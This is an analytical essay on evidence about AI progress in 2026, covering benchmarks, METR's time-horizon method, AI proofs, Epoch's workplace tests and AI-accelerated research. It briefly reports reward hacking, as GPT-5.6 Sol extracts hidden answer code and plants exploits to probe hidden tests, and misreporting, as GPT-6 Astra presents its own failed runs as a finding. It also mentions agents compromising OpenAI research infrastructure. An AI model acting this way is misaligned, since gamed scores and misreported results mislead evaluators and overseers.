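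That same month, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society notes that we shouldn't credit one system with what several systems did. This matters especially for AGI, because a company with five products that each do one thing well has not built a general intelligence.

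Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks are the hardest item in the table to judge. They range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery, and look ahead to the end of 2027. Marcus judged that no AI had managed any of them, which seems a little harsh for two tasks. One is to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are clearly relevant, although those games are much simpler than commercial ones. The other is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, as Astra did with the Navier–Stokes proof.

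Marcus could correctly reply that the tasks, as worded, require AI to handle any proof and almost any game, so one proof and a few dozen small games aren't enough. But showing success would then require a large trial across many games and proofs and, for an Oscar-calibre screenplay, judges who agree on what that means. A task can stay on the "not achieved" list for years simply because nobody has run such a trial.

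### Leaked answers, practice and small worlds

A model trained on a test's answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, a problem researchers call contamination. The usual protection is to hide the questions. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private and test models without internet access. Burnell and colleagues warn that many good existing benchmarks are fully public, so high scores on them are much weaker evidence of ability.

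Even when the test questions are hidden, a developer can still learn the format from the few games ARC Prize publishes, build thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. Games suit training by reward especially well because they are easy to score. A model might then become excellent at small turn-based games without getting better at learning in general.

ARC Prize's list suggests that skill at one kind of puzzle doesn't always carry over to another. In November, a model called Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. Anyone who treated the older puzzles as a general test of handling unfamiliar problems would have badly overrated both models. It is unclear whether the models at the top of the list would do just as badly on ARC Prize's next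 test.

*How to test for artificial general intelligence* describes a version of Turing's test in which a judge designs any task and reveals it only when the test begins, so developers can't train a system for it in advance. But different judges will set harder or easier tasks, so it would be difficult to compare this year's system with last year's.

A short intelligence test works fairly well on people because their abilities tend to go together, so a good score on one part is evidence about abilities the test leaves out. This may be becoming less true of machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gathered benchmark scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. On four of the benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models arrived, according to *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026).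 Part of the drop may be an artefact, because models that all score near the maximum differ mostly by chance. If the trend is real, each new test result is weaker evidence about untested abilities.

A system that can't remember yesterday's conversation falls short of a well-educated adult, whatever else it can do, but no single success can show that a system matches one. Failures are therefore often more informative than successes. But an apparent failure may result from how the test was run. Astra would have seemed unable to solve more than a third of ARC-AGI-3 if ARC Prize had used only its standard harness.

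All these tests are also short. ARC Prize's human players attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes each, and the questions about mugs and neon signs take seconds. Most paid work takes people hours or days, and a system that learns a game in ten minutes may still lose track of a project by the second day.

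## The length of task that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI systems perform on longer work by giving them tasks that it has also given to people. It reports the results as time horizons, usually at a 50% success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

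### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest amount to looking up a fact, while harder ones include training a classifier or debugging a complex system. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
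2. It puts the AI model in a harness and has the resulting agent attempt each task six times, up to a limit on time and tokens. A program scores each attempt.
3. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them.
4. For each agent, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time people needed.
5. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

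The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and log is the natural logarithm. α is higher for more capable agents. β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, with each doubling of t lowering the left side by β. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β). When p is 80%, the odds of success are four to one, which requires a shorter task. For example, if β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would then complete two-hour tasks about 80% of the time.

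An AI system with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length often succeeds every time on some and fails every time on others. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system's runs on one task were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if runs were independent. Running an agent again after it fails a task therefore often won't help.

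A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The agent usually finishes them several times faster, because it takes fewer steps and types faster. A long job that repeats a short task doesn't count as a long task. METR would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could divide them up.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do anybody's job for a day. METR times people who are new to each project, and someone who already knew the project would often be much quicker. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders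 of magnitude. Showing that AI meets a definition of AGI that covers most paid work, such as OpenAI's, therefore requires much more evidence than a long horizon in software.

### From four minutes to 27 hours

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. All but the last of the estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities again* by Cotra, who now works at METR.

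| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

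The last interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. When a model passes nearly all of them, METR can't tell how much harder they would have to be for the model to fail. In January METR had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of these took people eight hours or more. By May it was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on new, longer tasks. It estimated that the best public models could complete tasks up to 27 hours long when the answers were checkable, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

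The faster pace roughly fits the older record. Growth from one hour to 27 hours takes 4.75 doublings. About 20 months passed between March 2025 and November 2026, so each doubling took about 4.2 months. At the original pace of seven months per doubling, the best models would have reached only about seven hours. This check is crude because the one-hour and 27-hour figures are based on different tasks.

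The doubling time also depends on the starting year and the set of tasks. In January, METR's data gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the older set of tasks, the figure since 2023 had been 165 days. It fell partly because the new set lowered the estimated task length for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised it for GPT-5 by 55%. The November figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is well within this range. Growth has clearly been faster since 2023 than before, but it is much less clear that it is still getting faster.

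### How long until a month, or a year?

If horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the wait for a longer horizon is

doubling time × log₂(target length / present length)

A 167-hour work month is about 6.2 times as long as 27 hours, and a 2,000-hour work year is about 74 times as long.

| Target | Doublings needed | Wait at 3.6 months per doubling | Wait at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
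| Work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months (late summer 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |

Errors in the starting point make little difference to the projected dates. If the true horizon in November was 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, or just under 12 hours, every date would be about four months later, because making up the difference takes 1.2 doublings at 3.6 months each. If the true horizon was 2.3 times longer, every date would be about four months earlier. An error in the growth rate matters much more, since the slower rate adds 21 months to the wait for a work-year horizon.

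The growth may not stay exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the version of METR's data released in January. The curves fit past data about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR prefers the exponential because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But as METR notes, the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so growth that will level off in 2028 could still look exponential in 2026. Growth could also speed up if AI helps researchers build better AI.

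It isn't clear what would count as a year-long task, because METR only counts work that people can't easily split into independent pieces, and teams complete most year-long projects by splitting them. A horizon of 2,000 hours would still mean a 50% success rate on self-contained tasks that a program can mark.

### Checking the human times

Every time horizon depends on how long METR thinks the tasks take people, and for the longest tasks these times are mostly educated guesses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January set. The human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Measuring them is expensive, since timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work, assuming nobody gives up.

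In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include the uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. People's working speeds vary widely, and a systematic error as large as that variation would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

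METR's finding about growth is solid, even though its horizon lengths aren't. If the people METR timed had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the growth from one model to the next would look the same.

METR also averages only the successful human attempts. Someone who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed longer than the people who finished, so excluding failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for these attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR may also underestimate how fast horizons are growing if it tended to give its hardest tasks to its best engineers. Their speed would make long tasks look too short, which would lower the measured horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from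 METR.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether the time a task takes humans is a good measure of its difficulty for AI. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible one and estimated the difficulty of all 228 tasks from AI systems' results. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30 minutes, then climbed more or less steadily. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted results on tasks that weren't used to fit it better than a refined version of METR's method did, on all 12 measures they used.

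This mostly affects older systems. GPT-4 and the models that followed it were in the flat stretch, so some of their growth in minutes reflected little growth in ability. The growth from one hour to many hours happened where the relationship is nearly linear. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling got a chart almost identical to METR's. So the steady growth looks real, even if the estimated hours are somewhat off.

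The extrapolation is doubtful because nobody knows how hard AI systems find tasks that take people hundreds of hours. If difficulty levels off again as tasks get longer, the length of task that AI can complete could jump from a week to a year with only a modest improvement in the models. If difficulty rises more steeply, that length could stall while the models keep improving.

Cheating also complicates the measurement. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested on its standard harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. A run in which the model finds the answer key gives little evidence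 of whether it could have done the work, but scoring the run as a failure assumes that it couldn't.

The choice of statistical model affects the estimates more than it used to. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. This is small compared with the other uncertainties. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20% cut delays the projected date for reaching a given horizon by about five weeks.

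### Tasks that need judgment

Almost all results so far come from tasks that a program can score, which are also the tasks best suited to reinforcement learning. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that require judgment, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research.

In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR had already tested this sort of reasoning in September, when it used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

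AI models are getting better at designing evaluations. Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier METR's staff had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Opus 5.5's designs evidently still weren't good enough to use.

These results are hard to turn into a time horizon. There are only a few such tasks, so a doubling time would be meaningless. The ratings also depend on what METR's staff want from an evaluation, and the staff may be demanding. It would help to know how many designs by newly hired researchers the same staff would accept. The models' score of zero would be a serious failure if the staff accepted half of those designs, but much less informative if they accepted one in fifty. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks "are much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

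Still, the gap is roughly where the argument about rewards predicts it. The generation of models that completes 27-hour programming tasks can't reliably devise a test that experts want to use, though a good researcher could probably do so in less time. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a prominent sceptic of rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the result.

### Nine minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI

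A day after METR's update, the author and investor Ramez Naam argued that charts like METR's are "badly misleading about the current capabilities of AI". *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs at work inside the two companies. At 80% success, these data give horizons of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's estimates from benchmarks for the same models are about six hours and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

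The longer figures are conversions from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR measurements, and at least one looks too high. Naam quotes an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September, 133 times OpenAI's unadjusted figure. But METR's November measurement was 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon has to be shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is about a fifth as long, as in the earlier example, the ratio falls from 133 to about 27, which is still a very large gap.

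The 80% horizon is also the less reliable of METR's two figures. The logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) explained in January that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter and crosses 80% at a shorter task length. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in these horizons at about an order of magnitude.

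The work also differs from METR's tasks, which come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. A researcher at OpenAI may give an agent a job with half the requirements unstated, then reject the result because it solves the wrong problem. Naam makes this point about real work, and METR agrees. But some requests are impossible as stated, perhaps because the data doesn't exist, and these badly distort an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With β at 0.6, this shortens the 80% horizon to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, even though the agent is no worse at anything a person could do. Naam includes impossible tasks among the objections he answers.

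The two sides may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to the code, while someone estimating a job inside a company is presumably thinking of a colleague who knows it. A task that takes the colleague one hour might take a newcomer three, and METR would count it as a three-hour task.

The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27. Naam's ratio of 33 combines different tasks and possibly different ways of measuring time with a success rate that makes the gap look especially wide, so it doesn't measure an error in METR's chart. He is right about the practical consequence, though. A manager who read "27 hours" and gave an agent three days of ordinary research would usually be disappointed.

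Naam's claim about growth could matter more. If real work always lagged benchmarks by a factor of 33, or about five doublings, every date in the extrapolation would be 18 months later. But he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and the doubling time on benchmarks will be a poor guide to when AI can do long projects at work. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to settle this. Google has begun to publish similar figures, and Naam wants Anthropic to do the same.

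## How AI performs in research and ordinary work

Any estimate of how close AI is to general intelligence has to account for two results from October 2026. OpenAI's agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's staff gave them. OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which theoretical computer scientists had been unable to prove since 2002.

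### Three famous problems

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitable grid gives slightly more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, however small, the number of pairs is always below n^(1+δ) for large enough n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found an infinite family of arrangements that exceed this limit.

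The result came up during OpenAI's usual evaluation of the model, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, and OpenAI says the model solved the problem autonomously. People supplied the question, checked the answer and, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reported, substantially improved on it within weeks. But the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which specialists had not managed to do in 80 years. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself.

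The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which each variable gets one of k colours. Each rule links two variables, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. You can easily check whether all the rules can hold at once, by colouring one variable and using the rules to work out the others. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the problem becomes very hard as soon as a few rules must fail. His conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold from puzzles in which only 1% can. This means that no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which hardly anyone believes.

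Suppose you want to split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of such links, and Khot's conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee even slightly more.

People had proved a weaker version of the conjecture in 2018, so the AI had a lot of human work to build on. But according to Scott Aaronson's October post *The Mathocalypse*, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the AI proof uses a completely new construction.

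The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which would tightly limit how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a full proof. He and Claude had worked on it for roughly six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

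Alpöge says that, besides posing the question, he steered Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. He released the proof before he fully understood the mathematics in it.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers confirmed it in about a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several proof checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

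Understanding the proof takes longer. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks, found no error, and started a readable guide. On 22 November, his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) was a 265-page draft that still assumed 13 intermediate claims. Claude's proof was correct but evidently very roundabout, since within a week of the release Luke Sernau and collaborators had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length.

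### Originality

In 2025 it was reasonable to say that AI mostly recycled ideas. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives an example of good results from that time. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23, matched them on 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results in a few months.

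Nobody could say that of the three results of 2026. A critic can still insist that a new construction only rearranges old pieces, though most human mathematics does the same.

The three results don't test whether AI can find a good question, because Erdős, Khot and Riemann posed the questions. Khot's was itself a major contribution, since it organised two decades of other people's research. The results also don't give a success rate, because companies announce the problems their models solve and outsiders rarely learn how many others the models tried. The August failure on Riemann is one of the few exceptions. That same month, Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* noted that an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant open problems, again without a list of failures. The AlphaEvolve study was much less impressive but more informative about success rates,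 because the team reported all 67 attempts. Mathematicians now run their own test, First Proof, which has reached its second round, according to The Washington Post.

Proofs are also unusually easy to check, so a model can make thousands of mistakes and still end with a correct proof. Lean, a proof checker, can check everything except whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Experts had settled that in advance for the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic left it to AI readers for a 23 November proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Most paid work has neither a checker nor a precise statement of what the customer wants.

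### Epoch tries to automate Epoch

Epoch AI, the research group behind the capability index, has tested AI on its own work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his job, and they failed at all three. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that the agents did worst on the task that sounds easiest, moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. One agent copied the main text well but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

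The larger study, which came in October, tested six models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had roughly the same context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's researchers graded the work by hand against the standard they expect of employees, using a list of requirements for each task.

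Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. That doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had handed it in.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

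We should expect an average of 82% with no passes if a model must meet every requirement to pass a task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently. It would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time (0.82^20). To pass half the time, it would need to meet each requirement about 97% of the time. The model is therefore further from passing than the 18-point gap suggests, but if it closed that gap, it would start passing tasks rather suddenly.

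The faults were mostly errors of judgment. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but still crammed too much information into a chart, where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings.

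The agents also preferred their own output to better human work. This is perhaps their most serious fault, because an agent that mistakes its poor draft for the better piece will submit it instead of discarding it and trying again.

Epoch's employee standard is demanding. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but no model met the employee standard on any task, so the contractor's level must be below that standard. Many organisations pay for work of the contractor's quality. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

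A different choice of tasks changes the ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its poor results in software engineering. One company's 11 tasks can't represent all office work, but they are useful because the graders knew what the work was for.

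Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, has a milder view of the same models. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick says Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition, and that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His definition leaves out dealing with people and physical objects, and he notes that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

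In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten physical tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts. This is remarkable for a model that was not built to control robots, but no warehouse would accept a 39% failure rate, and real conditions are harder for a robot than simulated ones.

### More code, not much more software

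Programming should show the largest effects, because AI is very good at it and programmers adopted AI early. Two studies in 2026 measured the effects.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. This is good evidence against the idea that AI only produces bad code faster. But developers could have raised their count by splitting one change into two, and the firm would have undone only the changes whose faults somebody noticed.

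Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with software releases and downloads. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September, and downloads did not rise to match.

A little arithmetic shows how both figures can be true. If writing code takes a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part k times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

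1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

A 180% increase in code output means that code is written 2.8 times as fast. If writing code is 36% of the work, and the rest (deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing) takes as long as before, the work as a whole goes 1.3 times as fast, which matches the 30% increase in releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%.

The 36% is a value that makes the sum work, not a measurement, and 180% is the top of the range. Other things probably contribute. Developers may put more code into each release or start projects they never finish. Downloads are also limited by the number of people looking for a new app, which doesn't grow just because apps are cheaper to write.

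### Why the economic effects are still small

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

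Slow adoption explains part of this. If AI made the 16% of employees who use it daily 10% more productive and did nothing for anyone else, total output would rise by about 1.6%, which is hard to distinguish from other changes in the economy. But slow adoption can't explain all of it, because the programmers had adopted AI and still released only 30% more software.

Limited ability fits Epoch's results well. When work meets 82% of the requirements, someone still has to find and fix the faults, which can take nearly as long as doing the work properly from the start. One AI draft in February had so many small errors that Ho said he would rather rewrite it from scratch. Benchmark scores leave out this extra work. Ho points out that GPT-5.2 had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects remained muted. When a model does a task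 well enough, as with Epoch's basic charts, people can start using it quickly, at least in an office of AI researchers.

Bottlenecks would remain even if AI did each task perfectly. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, where asking good follow-ups during the conversation would become the hard part if Claude wrote better questions than the staff. He expects the bottleneck to keep shifting like this for a surprisingly long time, and warns that forecasts which reduce a job to one task will be too aggressive.

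Measurement is poor, but that probably explains less of the gap. If a firm passes its savings on to customers as lower prices, its profit may not change, so McKinsey's question would miss the gain. Official statistics also capture little of the value of a free chatbot. But counts of releases and downloads, which don't depend on prices, show the same gap.

On this evidence, bottlenecks and AI's incomplete abilities matter most in software, where adoption is high. Their importance is harder to judge in the rest of the economy because most firms haven't yet tried AI.

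### AI as normal technology

In the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They reasoned that four steps happen at different speeds: researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations rebuild themselves around them. The last step is slow. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work.

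In their view, a jump in benchmark scores is evidence about the first step but very little evidence about the last. The figures for programmers and the flat 37% both fit this view well.

The evidence from mathematics fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. They also expected AI to far outperform people, as it does in chess, in only a few kinds of real-world thinking. Research mathematics now looks like one of them. They could fairly reply that proofs, like chess games, are easy to score, but their claim would then cover only thinking that is harder to score.

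Their position has also become more precise. In late 2025 they published a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid change. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and were deployed soon. They therefore disagree mostly about how close that system is and whether anything will speed its arrival.

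The same group, Scott Alexander and colleagues, had already answered the original essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They argued that AI is spreading faster than the theory allows because doctors, lawyers and programmers use chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. Gallup's numbers only partly support this, since most people who use AI at work don't use it every day.

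Their stronger argument is that even if hospitals and law firms take decades to adapt, the companies that build AI can use a new model in their own research immediately. If that makes the next model arrive sooner, weak effects in the rest of the economy are poor evidence about how fast AI will improve.

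## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI helps developers build each new model sooner, past growth rates understate future ones. If AGI were six years away at the 2025 pace, it would be three years away at twice that pace, and less if the pace kept rising. But a rate measured in 2026, such as METR's estimate that time horizons double every 3.6 months, already includes whatever help AI gave researchers that year. Extrapolating that rate gives dates that are too late only if AI's help keeps growing.

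### The research loop

Developers improve their models by going round a loop:

1. Researchers pick a problem and think of a possible improvement, such as a better way to filter the training text. A bad choice can waste weeks.
2. Someone writes the code to try it. Agents now write much of this code, but people still have to find the bugs.
3. Researchers train one small model with the change and another without it. If a run needs two days of computing, it takes two days however fast anyone wrote the code.
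4. They work out whether the improvement was real or lucky, and whether it will hold up in a larger model. Checking this properly means more runs.
5. They put the improvements that worked into the training run for a new model, which can take months, and test the result for safety. Staff then use the new model in the next round.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's staff used agents more in every phase of research in August 2026 than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny share of the agents' output. Agents were especially good at fixing broken experiments. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues with such problems, and one team stopped holding them.

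Safety problems can also delay the cycle in which AI speeds up AI research. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reward training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

### Faster staff and faster progress

Suppose one research cycle takes 100 days, and staff spend 50 of them writing code and analysing results and 50 waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding and analysis four times as fast, they take 12.5 days and the whole cycle takes 62.5, so it is only 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the cycle would be only twice as fast, because the experiments would still take 50 days.

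This calculation is too rigid in assuming that the number of experiments stays the same, since staff with more time to think might plan better and need fewer. Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour an exponent of 0.55, allows for this. If AI sped up all staff work fourfold and research compute stayed the same, methods would improve about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). By either calculation, a company whose engineers write code four times as fast should expect much less than four times the progress.

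### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

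METR's main published measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

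Reasoning models don't explain this doubling very well. Epoch AI found a steeper trend for them that began in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes more than a year of it.

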